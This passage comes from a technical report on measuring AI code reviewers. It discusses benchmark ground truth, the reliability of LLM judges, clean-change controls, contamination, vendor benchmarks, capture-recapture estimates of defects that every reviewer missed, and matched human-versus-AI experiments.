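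When one reviewer's findings are the ground truth, a second, equally good reviewer will usually miss some of them. Suppose a change has ten problems and each reviewer notices four, independently of the other. The second reviewer will find on average 1.6 of the first reviewer's four, and so score 40%. An AI reviewer that scores 40% would then be as good as either person. In general, if reviewers notice problems independently, each one's expected score is their own detection rate.

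Real reviewers are not independent. People probably notice many of the same things, which would raise a second person's score. An AI reviewer with different strengths would not get this advantage, even if it found as many problems. The exact human score is therefore unknown, but it could be far below 100%. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, only 52% of reviewers found an ordinary planted bug. In a METR study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

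When human comments are the ground truth, a low AI score does not show whether AI is below human level. To find out, researchers would have to give the same code changes to a new group of human reviewers and score their comments against the same ground truth.

Kumar claims that the SWE-PRBench results show AI review is "far below human expert performance", but acknowledges that no human baseline is available. Kumar suggests that a second reviewer might find 50% to 70% of the issues, citing Bacchelli and Bird, but their study did not measure a detection rate.

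SWR-Bench and MCR-Bench also favor people by leaving out pull requests where a later fix showed that the reviewers had missed a defect. This makes the lists of defects more complete, but it also removes the cases in which an AI reviewer could have done better than people. Traced defects have the opposite bias, since the original reviewers missed all of them.

A low score shows that an AI reviewer would not replace the comments people were making. In c-CRAB, the tools commented on design, documentation and maintainability much less often than people did. Zhang and colleagues think this is because such comments often depend on a project's own conventions. A team that dropped human review would lose many of these comments.

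### How reliable are the AI judges?

Two reviewers can describe the same defect in entirely different words. In one of the c-CRAB examples, a person and Codex both warned that a function could crash on badly formed input. Their comments scored zero on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping wording. Most recent benchmarks therefore use a language model to judge whether a comment matches the listed issue.

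Judges agree much more closely on whether a reviewer found a known defect than on whether a comment is useful. In CR-Bench-v2, the three judges put Gemini Code Assist's detection rate at 7.5%, 8.1% and 8.6%, but the share of its comments that were useful at 58%, 78% and 98%. The reported usefulness figure of 78.0% is the average of those last three.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. GPT-5.4 judged 99% of the comments from GPT-5.2's single pass to be useful under the main prompt, but only 35% of the same comments under a prompt meant to be more lenient. The measured detection rate fell less, from 31% to 24%. Under the main prompt, the judge is supposed to label a comment as noise only if it is "really" annoying or unhelpful, which may explain some of the high scores.

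Researchers have compared the judges with people in different ways. Several report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Benchmark | Judge | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 comments | 71.7% with the majority of three experts |
| SWE-PRBench | GPT-5.2 | 30 comments | kappa 0.75 |
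| SWR-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 reviews | kappa at least 0.71 |
| MCR-Bench | GPT-5.2 Pro | 10% of comments | weighted kappa 0.73 |

The experts in CR-Bench-v2 agreed with each other on only 48% to 75% of the comments, so the judge's 71.7% is not as low as it seems. The experts chose among three labels: a match with the known defect, another valid suggestion, and noise. Most of the judge's errors were matches that it labelled as valid suggestions, so it may slightly underestimate the detection rate. The sample was only 60 comments, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 81%, and all of them came from one reviewer, GPT-5.2 with revision. Nobody checked the other two judges against people.

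Pereira and colleagues argue that the judge can replace an individual expert once we account for the cost of the expert's time. This conclusion depends on the size of the allowance for cost. In their statistical test, the judge qualified to replace none of the three experts with a small allowance, and two of them with a larger one.

Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using a judge with the choices of three experts, who picked the better review in 1,000 pairs. A judge that checked each review against the list of issues agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.53 to 0.62). A judge that gave each review an overall quality score did clearly worse (0.31 to 0.45). The judge should therefore get a specific question about a specific defect, and people should check a sample of its answers.

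### Clean changes as controls

A test set also needs changes without known defects, because they may cause most of the false alarms in daily use. CR-Bench-v2 has none. SWR-Bench shows how much including them affects the results.

Zeng and colleagues counted a pull request as clean only if it had no requested changes and no later fix revealed a defect in it. They looked for such defects with SZZ, an algorithm that traces fixes back to the changes that introduced the fault. They also chose clean pull requests similar in size to the others, so that a reviewer could not score well just by commenting on large changes. Annotators then checked the labels by hand.

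With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the review tool PR-Review had a precision of 17% over the whole set. The breakdown by number of issues implies that its precision was about 33% on the pull requests with known issues. It averaged about 1.3 comments per pull request both on those and on the clean ones, so a developer could learn almost nothing from the number of comments about whether a change needed work.

Half of the pull requests in SWR-Bench are clean by design, so that share does not reflect how common clean changes are in practice. If nine out of ten were clean and the tool behaved the same way, its precision would fall to about 3%. Evaluators should report results for clean and faulty changes separately so each team can calculate precision for its own mix of changes.

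These figures count every comment on a clean change as a false alarm, which may be too strict. Two of the c-CRAB researchers read 92 comments by AI tools and judged 84% of them useful, although the tools rarely raised the same concerns as people. But Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms about functional issues and attributed 48% to a failure to understand the surrounding code and 16% to vague advice. The two studies used different tools, and c-CRAB counted any suggestion that would improve the code as useful. To find out how many of a particular tool's comments on clean changes are false alarms, people have to read a sample of them.

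### Public fixes and outdated models

Language models learn from public code, which includes the bug reports and fixes behind most of these benchmarks. A model may therefore recall a defect it could not have found by reading the change. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the detection rates in CR-Bench-v2. SWR-Bench has a similar risk because it uses the same well-known Python projects as SWE-Bench.

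To reduce the chance that models had already seen the code in SWE-PRBench, Kumar chose pull requests from a recent six-month period and favored less popular projects, which are less likely to be in training data. Kumar also removed pull requests that closely resembled known benchmarks. These steps do not guarantee that a model has not seen the code, and they protect less with each new model trained on later data. Kumar recommends that future tests use only pull requests merged after a model's training data ends. For traced defects, the date of the fix matters most, because the fix and the bug report reveal the answer.

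Martian's online benchmark uses new pull requests to avoid testing models on code they were trained on, but it has to rely on developers' reactions because nobody yet knows which defects the code contains. A private code base is another option, if the model's developer has not trained on it. If the AI reviewer has access to the repository or the internet, the test must also prevent it from looking up the later fix.

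Most published scores come from models generations behind those of December 2026. CR-Bench-v2 appeared in November 2026, but its strongest reviewer was GPT-5.2. SWE-PRBench includes GPT-4o, and Kumar and colleagues tested models as they were in March 2026. Current models probably find more defects, so a detection rate of one third should not be quoted as the limit of AI review.

Zeng and colleagues ran the same tool with different models on SWR-Bench, which gives some idea of how scores change between model generations. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of functional issues found rose from 44% to 65%, but precision on those issues stayed at about 15%. A newer model may therefore find many more defects without becoming more precise. This is only one comparison, and better instructions or checks on the model's own findings could also raise precision.

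### Vendors that win their own tests

Jai surveyed the benchmarks that AI review vendors had published by February 2026 and found that every vendor ranked first in its own. Jai writes for DeepSource, a vendor that had just published its own benchmark.

The vendor Greptile reported that its tool caught 82% of the bugs in 50 pull requests from five projects. The tool scored 45% when a competitor, Augment Code, ran a test on the same projects. Jai cites this as an example of how much results on the same projects can depend on who runs the test. Some of the difference may come from the ground truth, because Greptile listed one bug per pull request and Augment Code added further issues. With only 50 pull requests, the 82% also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 69% to 90%.

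An independent benchmark only partly solves the problem, because vendors can choose which result to advertise. In early 2026, CodeRabbit and Baz each announced that they ranked first in Martian's online benchmark. Both claims can be true, because CodeRabbit cited its F1 score and Baz cited its precision.

This can happen even when vendors are honest. Whoever designs a test decides which projects to include, what counts as a bug and whether a partial match is enough. They tend to make choices that suit a tool built on the same assumptions. Jai recommends publishing the data and hiding the tools' names from the judge. A buyer can also ask for the list of defects and the raw comments, and score a sample independently.

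### Assembling a set for one team

A team with a few years of bug reports can build its own test set from fixes made after the model's training cutoff. It should trace each fix to the change that introduced the defect, and have a developer read that change to confirm that the defect was visible there. This review fills the gap in CR-Bench-v2's detectability filter. Fixes that only add code need to be traced by hand, or the set will contain too few defects caused by missing checks.

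The number of defects in the test set determines how precise the result can be. If a reviewer finds 17 of 50 defects, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 22% to 48%. If it finds 170 of 500, the interval runs from about 30% to 38%. A small team will rarely have 500 suitable defects, but 50 are enough to distinguish a reviewer that finds a tenth of them from one that finds half. The team can also plant rare but serious kinds of defects, as long as it reports those results separately.

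## Estimating the defects that every reviewer missed

A test set shows how well a reviewer finds known defects, but after a review, a team wants to know how many defects are still in its own code. Inspection researchers have estimated that number by planting defects and counting how many the reviewers find, and by comparing the findings of reviewers who worked independently. Both methods tend to underestimate it, sometimes by a lot.

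### Planting defects

Mills proposed planting in 1972 for software testing, according to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. Someone adds a known number of defects to the code before the review. The method assumes that reviewers find the same share of the real defects as of the planted ones:

real defects in total = real defects found × defects planted ÷ planted defects found

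Suppose a team plants 20 defects, and a reviewer finds 10 of them and 12 real ones. The reviewer found half of the planted defects, so the team estimates that the code had 24 real defects and that 12 remain.

The estimate is too low if planted defects are easier to find than real ones, and early critics of the method argued that they are much easier. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted defects but only 16 of 40 real ones. Applying the 80% detection rate for planted defects to the real ones gives an estimate of 20 real defects with four missed, when the reviewer actually missed 24. This is a concern with AI reviewers, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored far higher on planted mistakes than on real issues.

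A team can reduce the problem by putting back real defects that it fixed in the past. But somebody eventually noticed those defects, so they may be easier to find than the ones everyone has missed.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second sample. If many animals in the second sample already have marks, the population is probably small. In code review, a defect that one reviewer finds is "marked", and a second reviewer who finds it too "recaptures" it. The simplest formula is:

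total defects = first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count ÷ number found by both

Suppose the first reviewer finds 24 defects and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second found half of the defects the first found, so presumably found half of all the defects. The estimated total is therefore twice 20, or 40, which is the same as 24 × 20 ÷ 12. Together the reviewers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32, which leaves an estimated eight that both missed.

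| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 12 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed | 8 | estimate: 12 × 8 ÷ 12 = 8 |

If the reviewers found no defects in common, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. It gives 39.4 in the example.

The method assumes that both reviewers examine the same version of the code and work independently. The estimate falls if they confer, because they find more defects in common, and rises if they specialize in different kinds of defect, because they find fewer in common. Reviewers may differ in ability, but a given reviewer must be equally likely to find each defect.

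The estimate also depends on accurate counts. If each reviewer in the example had raised four more false alarms and nobody had removed them, the estimated number of missed defects would double from 8 to 16. If someone had instead counted three matching pairs of comments as separate defects because their wording differed, the estimate would rise from 8 to 18. Both errors are likely with AI reviewers, which can raise many false alarms and describe the same defect in several ways.

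### When some defects are hard for everyone

Real defects are not equally easy to find, and this can ruin the estimate. Suppose the code has 20 easy defects, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, the results are:

| | 20 easy defects | 20 hard defects | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
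| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Found by at least one | 19.8 | 3.8 | 23.6 |
| Missed by both | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4, or about 24 defects in total. This implies that the reviewers missed less than one defect, when they missed about 16. The reviewers agree on nearly everything because they both found the easy defects, and the formula gives a low estimate of missed defects when agreement is high.

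The usual 95% confidence interval doesn't help here. It has an upper limit of about 26 defects, because a large overlap makes the estimate look precise.

Wagner describes a measure, taken from work by Littlewood and colleagues, that helps to state the problem exactly. A defect's "difficulty" is the probability that a given technique or reviewer misses it. The covariance between two reviewers' difficulties shows how far they have trouble with the same defects. The expected overlap is then:

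overlap = total defects × (first detection rate × second detection rate + covariance)

In the example, both detection rates are 50% and the covariance is 0.16, so the overlap is 40 × (0.25 + 0.16) = 16.4. The formula for the total is right only if the covariance is zero, which can happen even if defects vary in difficulty. If the second reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each defect, the overlap would be ten and the estimate would be the correct 40. If the second reviewer instead found 90% of the defects that are hard for the first and 10% of the others, the estimate would be 111.

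In principle, estimating easy and hard defects separately would solve the problem. The easy ones give 18 × 18 ÷ 16.2 = 20, and the hard ones give 2 × 2 ÷ 0.2 = 20. But with an average overlap of 0.2, the reviewers would have no hard defect in common about four times in five. To get a usable estimate, a team would need much more code and a way to tell which defects are hard.

### How the estimates performed in inspection studies

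Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs first applied capture-recapture to inspections in the early 1990s. Inspectors searched requirements and design documents independently before their meetings. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is weak support, since inspectors who have all missed a defect have no reason to doubt an estimate that is too low.

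Briand, El-Emam and colleagues ran a better test, using data from NASA experiments in which software professionals read eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the estimates with the known totals. They tried several estimators, which make different assumptions. The jackknife, for example, allows for some defects being harder to find than others and uses the number of inspectors who found each defect. In its simplest form, its estimate of missed defects rises with the number of defects that only one inspector found.

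| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All inspectors and all defects alike | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in ability (for two, the simple formula) | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

The simple formula gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs, presumably because the two inspectors had found no defects in common. The errors in the table are percentages of all the defects, so the percentage error in the number missed can be much larger. If two inspectors find 20 of 40 defects and the estimated total is 45% too low, that total is 22, which implies they missed 2 defects instead of 20.

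Briand and colleagues concluded that capture-recapture needs at least four inspectors, and recommended the jackknife estimator. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* later reported that most evaluations recommended the same estimator, and called for more experience with real projects.

Using four reviewers reduces the effect of shared difficulty but does not remove it. Four reviewers with the same 90% and 10% chances as before would find about 27 of the 40 defects. The simplest jackknife estimate of the total would be about 31, which implies four missed defects instead of the actual 13. A defect that no reviewer can recognize does not affect the overlap, however many reviewers there are.

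Briand and colleagues tried scaling the estimates up by their usual error, with two and three inspectors, but could not recommend it. The median error came close to zero, but estimates for individual documents were often still far too low or far too high. With two inspectors, the correction also multiplied the variance of the jackknife's errors by 3.7.

Another method, by Wohlin and Runeson, sorts defects by how many inspectors found each one and extends the resulting curve to estimate how many nobody found. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) found that this method was no more accurate than the best capture-recapture estimators. But choosing between the curve and the jackknife, depending on how well the curve fitted, prevented extreme errors for teams of four or more.

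#### Deciding whether to inspect again

A team that only wants to decide whether to review the code again may not need an accurate defect count. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999) tested this with simulated code inspections, each with 30 defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's estimator for two inspectors because it always produces an estimate and usually leads to better decisions than never inspecting again.

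That recommendation works poorly when some defects are much harder to find than others. In one set of simulations, two equally able inspectors faced ten easy defects and 20 hard ones, and found 41% of them on average. The simple formula's median estimate of the total was 57% too low, and Chapman's version did little better. Under a rule to inspect again whenever the team had found less than 57% of the defects, Chapman's estimate led to the right decision in only 19 of 1,000 simulated inspections. When the defects differed only moderately in difficulty, the simple formula's median error was 10%.

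#### Estimates that were too high

Not every study found underestimation. Runeson and Wohlin (1998) used C programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*. Their basic estimates were consistently too high, according to Briand and colleagues. They attributed this to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects, which leaves little room for an estimate to be too low. An adjustment based on past inspections improved the estimates.

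*Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used requirements documents from a student course, with natural defects made by the students. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Because the defects were natural, some of the apparent overestimate may be real defects that nobody found, but the result is still a reason not to treat every estimate as a guaranteed minimum.

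Most of this evidence comes from requirements documents, and none from AI reviewers. The general lesson follows from the arithmetic, so it should also apply to AI code review, but the error rates may differ.

### How much AI reviewers overlap

Few teams can spare four people to inspect the same code, but a team can run an AI reviewer as many times as it is willing to pay for. However, several runs may all miss the same defects.

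#### Repeated runs of one model

Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times on SWR-Bench, which lists about 950 issues that human reviewers had raised. Only 27 issues turned up in all five runs. When they compared different models, only 36 issues turned up in every model's results. They interpret the small overlaps as a sign that detection is partly random.

But 27 is also far more than chance would produce. The highest detection rate of any model in the study was 36%, and five independent runs at that rate would have about six issues in common. The model evidently finds some issues nearly every time and others hardly ever, which makes capture-recapture underestimate the number of missed defects.

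The researchers then had a model merge several reviews of the same change into one. Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the detection rate from 14% to 30%, while precision stayed at about 17%, judging by the reported F1 scores. Merging five Flash reviews gave a slightly higher F1 score than one review by Gemini 2.5 Pro, for less than two thirds of the cost. The gains became much smaller beyond five reviews.

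If the ten runs had been independent, they would have found about 78% of the issues. The merging step may have dropped some correct findings, but most of the gap probably comes from issues that the model repeatedly missed. Many of these were matters of taste, since most issues in SWR-Bench concern maintainability. Merging reviews is therefore a good way to find more issues, but many may remain even when the last few runs add little. The models are old, and newer ones may vary more or less between runs.

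#### Models from different companies

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) analysed two months of code reviews at one software organization, up to June 2026. Between two and four models independently reviewed each of 18 items. A person then checked their findings with help from a Claude model and confirmed 154 issues. Of these, 87 (56%) were found by only one model, 43 by two, ten by three and 14 by four.

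The table shows the overlap for the four pairs of models with the most issues between them. The last column applies the capture-recapture formula to Stone's counts. The estimate depends on how the unshared issues were divided between the two models, so the column gives the highest possible value, which comes from an even split.

| Pair | Found by either | Found by both | Overlap | Highest possible estimate of issues missed by both |
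|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 76 | 27 | 36% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max | 67 | 30 | 45% | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max | 56 | 18 | 32% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | 48 | 17 | 35% | 14 |

These are limits on what the formula would estimate, and the true number of missed issues could be much higher. Stone notes that severe defects still got past the models and reached later checks, but gives no count.

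Adding a second model helped. In the first two pairs, the models together found 48% and 38% more issues than one of them did on average. Stone reports a much larger gain, from 34% of all issues with one provider to 57% with two. That comparison overstates the benefit, because it counts issues as missed even when the provider's models never reviewed the code containing them. For example, Kimi K2.6 found 47% of the issues in the items it reviewed, but its figure in this calculation is 31%.

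Stone takes the low overlap, a median of 37%, as a sign that models from different companies have different blind spots. This is plausible, but two reviewers who each found 54% of the defects independently would have the same overlap, even if neither was better at finding particular kinds of defects. No model reviewed the same code twice under the same conditions, so the study cannot show whether a second company's model adds more than a second run of the first. Zeng and colleagues tried merging reviews from different models and from repeated runs of one model, and both improved the results.

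The data are also limited because they come from one organization and one code base, and because the Claude model that helped draft the lists of confirmed issues belonged to the same family as some of the reviewers. AI agents kept many of the records of which model found which issue, and Stone found and corrected one case in which they had missed some of a model's findings. Any remaining errors of this kind would make the overlap look too small. Because the lists consist almost entirely of issues that the models found, they cannot show what all the models missed.

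#### A model and a person

An AI reviewer and a person seem more likely to miss different defects than two AI reviewers are, but a small overlap between their findings can be misleading. The tools tested on c-CRAB, for example, rarely raised the same concerns as people. If the person mostly comments on design and the AI on logic errors, the formula will give a huge number of missed defects because the two were looking for different things. The comparison has to cover only one class of defect that both were asked to find.

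### Making an estimate

A team should start by choosing one class of defect to estimate, such as functional defects, and giving every reviewer the same version of the code and the same task. The best pair is usually an AI reviewer and a person who has not seen its comments. If no person is available, two models from different companies are better than two runs of one model, which are the most likely to miss the same defects. If a model wrote the code, neither reviewer should come from the same model family, since it may overlook the same defects as the author. With four or more reviewers, the team can use the jackknife, but four runs of one model do not count as four reviewers.

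The team then has to remove the false alarms and decide which findings describe the same defect. It should work from the separate reviews, because a merged review doesn't show who found what. A single pull request rarely contains enough defects for a reliable estimate, so it makes sense to combine the counts from many. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) recommend reporting an interval rather than a single number in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*. In the example with 24 and 20 findings, the 95% interval runs from no missed defects to about 16. With ten times as many findings in the same proportions, the estimate is 80 missed defects and the interval runs from about 48 to 111.

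The team should report each reviewer's count, the overlap, the number of distinct defects found, and the estimate with its interval. It should also report who the reviewers were and which class of defect they looked for. If it has several pairs of reviewers, it should report each pair's result, because a large difference between the results suggests that at least one pair has shared blind spots or different specialities.

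Planted defects can help check for shared blind spots. The team can reintroduce old defects of a kind it suspects is hard to find, such as a missing permission check, and see whether every reviewer misses them. If so, the team can learn almost nothing about defects of that kind from the capture-recapture estimate.

For reviewers with the same task and carefully checked findings, the estimate is best read as a lower bound on the number of defects they missed. Defects that are hard for one reviewer to find are usually hard for the other, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The bound is not strict, because chance or different specialities can push the estimate above the true number. In the first example, the team could fairly report that the reviewers found 32 defects and probably missed at least eight, and give the interval. It can then count the escaped defects that turn up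 over the following months. If the count already exceeds the estimate, the team knows that its reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

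## Comparing AI and human reviewers on equal terms

A published human detection rate is a poor standard for an AI reviewer because it depends on which defects the code contained and how the reviewers worked. A human rate can be a fair standard if people and the AI review the same changes under similar conditions. Few researchers have run such a test, so most comparisons have to start with a published rate and at least correct it for the mix of defects.

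### Correcting for the mix of defects

Wagner lists how often code readers missed each type of defect, using data from Basili and Selby. Subtracting his figures from 100% gives the detection rates:

| Type of defect | Found by code readers |
|---|---|
| Computation | 70.9% |
| Initialization | 64.6% |
| Interface | 46.7% |
| Control flow | 42.8% |
| Data | 20.7% |
| Cosmetic | 16.7% |

The predicted overall rate for a set of changes is the sum of each type's rate multiplied by its share of the defects. If half the defects are computation defects and half are data defects, these readers would find 0.5 × 70.9% + 0.5 × 20.7%, or 46%. If nine in ten are data defects, they would find 0.1 × 70.9% + 0.9 × 20.7%, or 26%. Their score differs by 20 points even though they are equally good in both cases.

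A difference in the mix of defects can even reverse a comparison. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 80% of computation defects and 30% of data defects, beating the readers by about nine points on each. If its test set has nine data defects for every computation defect, it finds 35% of defects overall. Someone who compares this with the readers' 46% on an even mix would conclude that the AI is 11 points worse.

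The mix of defect types also varies between real systems. In figures Wagner cites for two IBM database systems, missing or wrong functions made up 12% of the defects in one and 2% in the other, while interface defects made up 2% and 10%. He concludes that the mix depends strongly on the kind of software.

A fair comparison applies both reviewers' detection rates for each defect type to the same mix of defects, preferably the mix in the team's own code. Wagner's rates are only a rough guide to human performance, because they come from a single study that he warns may not generalize.

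Severity can distort an overall rate in the same way. Wagner describes a test in which three static analysis tools for Java together found 81% of the known defects. Most of those defects were minor, and the tools found only 22% of the most severe ones.

### Which defects AI reviewers catch

The AI reviewers in CR-Bench-v2, the benchmark of defects traced back from later fixes, did not share this weakness. Pereira and colleagues break down detection rates by severity, type and the quality that each defect harmed. The table shows results after each model revised its review, for all groups with at least 13 defects except usability, which largely duplicates the low-severity group.

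| Group | Defects | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 56 | 46% | 49% | 24% | 16% |
| Medium severity | 105 | 27% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Low severity | 13 | 26% | 31% | 23% | 8% |
| Structural | 144 | 36% | 34% | 23% | 14% |
| Interface, integration and system | 19 | 30% | 37% | 25% | 14% |
| Harms correct function | 105 | 30% | 31% | 20% | 13% |
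| Harms reliability | 41 | 40% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Harms compatibility | 13 | 44% | 44% | 33% | 13% |

The two GPT-5 models found a larger share of the high-severity defects than of the medium-severity ones. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 34. The other two models showed no clear difference. Severity may also explain the higher detection rate for reliability defects, since most of them were high-severity.

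If half of a team's defects were high severity and half medium, GPT-5.2 would find about 36% of them. If only one in ten were high severity and the rest medium, it would find about 29%. The benchmark's overall figure is 33%.

Wagner's human rates can't be applied directly to the same 174 defects because the categories don't match. The "structural" category covers faulty logic, arithmetic, control flow and initialization, for which his rates range from 43% to 71%. CR-Bench-v2 has only three data defects, the type his code readers found hard, and that is too few for a comparison. All 174 defects had also escaped the projects' own reviews, so they were probably harder for people to find than the defects in the older experiment.

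Kumar and colleagues found larger differences by defect type. Each of their five models detected about 70% of the security problems but only 13% to 25% of the logic bugs, and four detected no performance problems. The test set probably explains much of the security result, because the researchers planted many simple vulnerabilities in short snippets and took many of the other defects from real pull requests with unreliable labels. The 70% is therefore not a reliable general rate for security defects. One of the researchers also works at a company that sells AI code review.

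### Other conditions that affect the score

#### Time and computing budget

The time allowed for human review varies widely between experiments. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, people spent a median of about 50 minutes on each short piece of code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with planted faults, participants had at most ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. To finish a file in that time, they had to read at least 460 lines an hour, nearly four times the rate Fagan gave for preparation.

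AI reviewers also do better when they can use more computation. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5-mini's detection rate rose from 23% to 34% when it could revise its review. The trained critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* submitted the best of 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, while each person wrote one.

Giving AI and human reviewers the same amount of money is impractical. A review by Claude Haiku 4.5 cost Kumar and colleagues about $0.003. At $60 an hour, 50 minutes of a developer's time costs $50, which would buy more than 16,000 of those reviews. It makes more sense to give each side the budget it would have in daily use, then test a larger one for each. OpenAI has studied how budget affects its own reviewer.

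#### Instructions

Human reviewers and the AI also need the same instructions, including how sure to be before reporting a problem. Otherwise, a difference in detection rates may reflect only a difference in willingness to comment. In CR-Bench-v2, for example, the model's revision prompt includes the advice that "it's better to report a potential bug than miss a real one". People given that advice would probably report more as well.

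#### Access to the code base

Human reviewers can usually open any file in the project, but the four models in CR-Bench-v2 saw only the diff. However, more context doesn't always help a model. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 Turbo one changed file at a time. When they gave it all the changed files together, it found fewer of the issues that people had raised.

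Knowledge of the project is harder to equalize, because a maintainer may remember why an odd-looking line is there and an outsider with the same files would not. An experiment should therefore report results for maintainers and outsiders separately.

#### Fatigue and order

People tire, which is why Fagan limited meetings to two hours. Crupi and colleagues also cite research by Fregnan and others in which the order of the files affected whether reviewers noticed a bug. Each person should therefore review the changes in short sessions and in a different random order. The AI reviewer should start afresh on each change, so that earlier changes cannot influence its review.

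#### Repeated runs

A model's findings vary between runs, so the average score over several runs is a better estimate of what a single run achieves than one run's score. If the team plans to merge the findings of five runs in practice, it should test the merged review and count its false alarms. A merged review that beats one person does not show that a single run would. The team should decide whether the single-run average or the merged review will count as the model's result before it sees any results.

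### A matched experiment

The experiment needs a set of changes with known defects and about as many clean ones of similar size. Nobody should tell the reviewers how many are clean. Neither the model nor the participants should have seen the defects before, and the mix of defects should roughly match what the team usually faces.

The AI reviews every change, and at least two people review each one independently. With two people per change, 96 faulty and 96 clean changes require 384 human reviews. At half an hour each, these take 192 hours, or 12 hours per person for 16 people. The large amount of time required may explain why few researchers have run such experiments.

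Someone then rewrites all the findings in a common format, since judges might otherwise recognize the AI by its style. The judges decide whether each finding matches the known defect, identifies another real defect or is a false alarm. They need to judge human findings as strictly as the AI's. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* is a good model because its raters did not know who had written a critique and never rated their own in the evaluation. When people rated their own work during data collection, they typically gave it higher scores than independent raters did.

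If a reviewer finds a real defect that is not on the list, the researchers should add it and check whether the other reviewers found it. They should report the detection rate on this extended list separately, because extending the list favors reviewers who submit many findings.

#### How many defects are enough

For a detection rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with n defects is about 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n). Researchers need about 96 defects for a margin of 10 percentage points either way, and four times as many, or about 384, for a margin of five points. To estimate the rate for each type of defect with a margin of 10 points, they need about 96 defects of each type.

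These numbers apply to one reviewer's rate. The difference between two reviewers is less certain, but the researchers can reduce the uncertainty by comparing them defect by defect. Here is an invented result for one AI reviewer and one person:

| | Person found | Person missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI found | 30 | 26 |
| AI missed | 10 | 30 |

The AI found 56 of the 96 defects (58%) and the person found 40 (42%), a difference of 17 percentage points. Only the 36 defects that exactly one of them found affect this difference. The paired 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 28 points. Wrongly treating the results as coming from two separate sets of defects would widen it to about 3 to 31. The table also shows that together they found 66 defects (69%), which is the more useful figure if the AI will work alongside the person.

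To show that the AI is at most 10 points worse than people, a team needs the interval for the difference to stay above −10. If the two reviewers are equally good and disagree as often as in the example, this takes about 144 defects, and more if the team wants a high chance of passing the test.

When a change contains several defects, the results for those defects are not independent. Pereira and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by drawing whole pull requests at random, with replacement, and recalculating the scores 1,000 times (a bootstrap). They also compared single-pass and revised reviews of the same pull requests. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, revision raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate by 11.5 points, with an interval of 4.6 to 18.4. GPT-5.2 gained 3.4 points, but its interval included zero. The same judge should also score both sides of a comparison, because some judges score more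 leniently than others.

#### How many people are enough

The number of people needed depends on how much individuals differ. Wagner cites work in which individual inspectors' detection rates had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, while the highest standard deviation among Basili and Selby's code readers was 28. Estimating the average detection rate to within 10 points would require about five people in the first case and 30 in the second. Thirty is probably more than necessary, because some of the variation comes from chance in which defects each person noticed.

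### Studies that scored people and models on the same items

No study here meets all these conditions, and most of the models tested are well behind those of December 2026. The closest study is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, from 2024. OpenAI paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review short pieces of code that other contractors had inserted bugs into. The reviewers could run the code and look things up. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained to criticize code, each caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers did.

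The choice of bugs, if anything, put the models at a disadvantage, because the contractors who inserted them had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. But the human reviewers reported far fewer nonexistent bugs and made far fewer trivial complaints. The researchers thought people missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and less often because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard, so the result may partly reflect a different threshold for commenting. It also applies only to short code without a surrounding project, and the researchers acknowledge that some people could surely have beaten the models.

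In the 2024 experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4 and human reviewers was small. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, while developers who worked without those reviews found a median of 50%.

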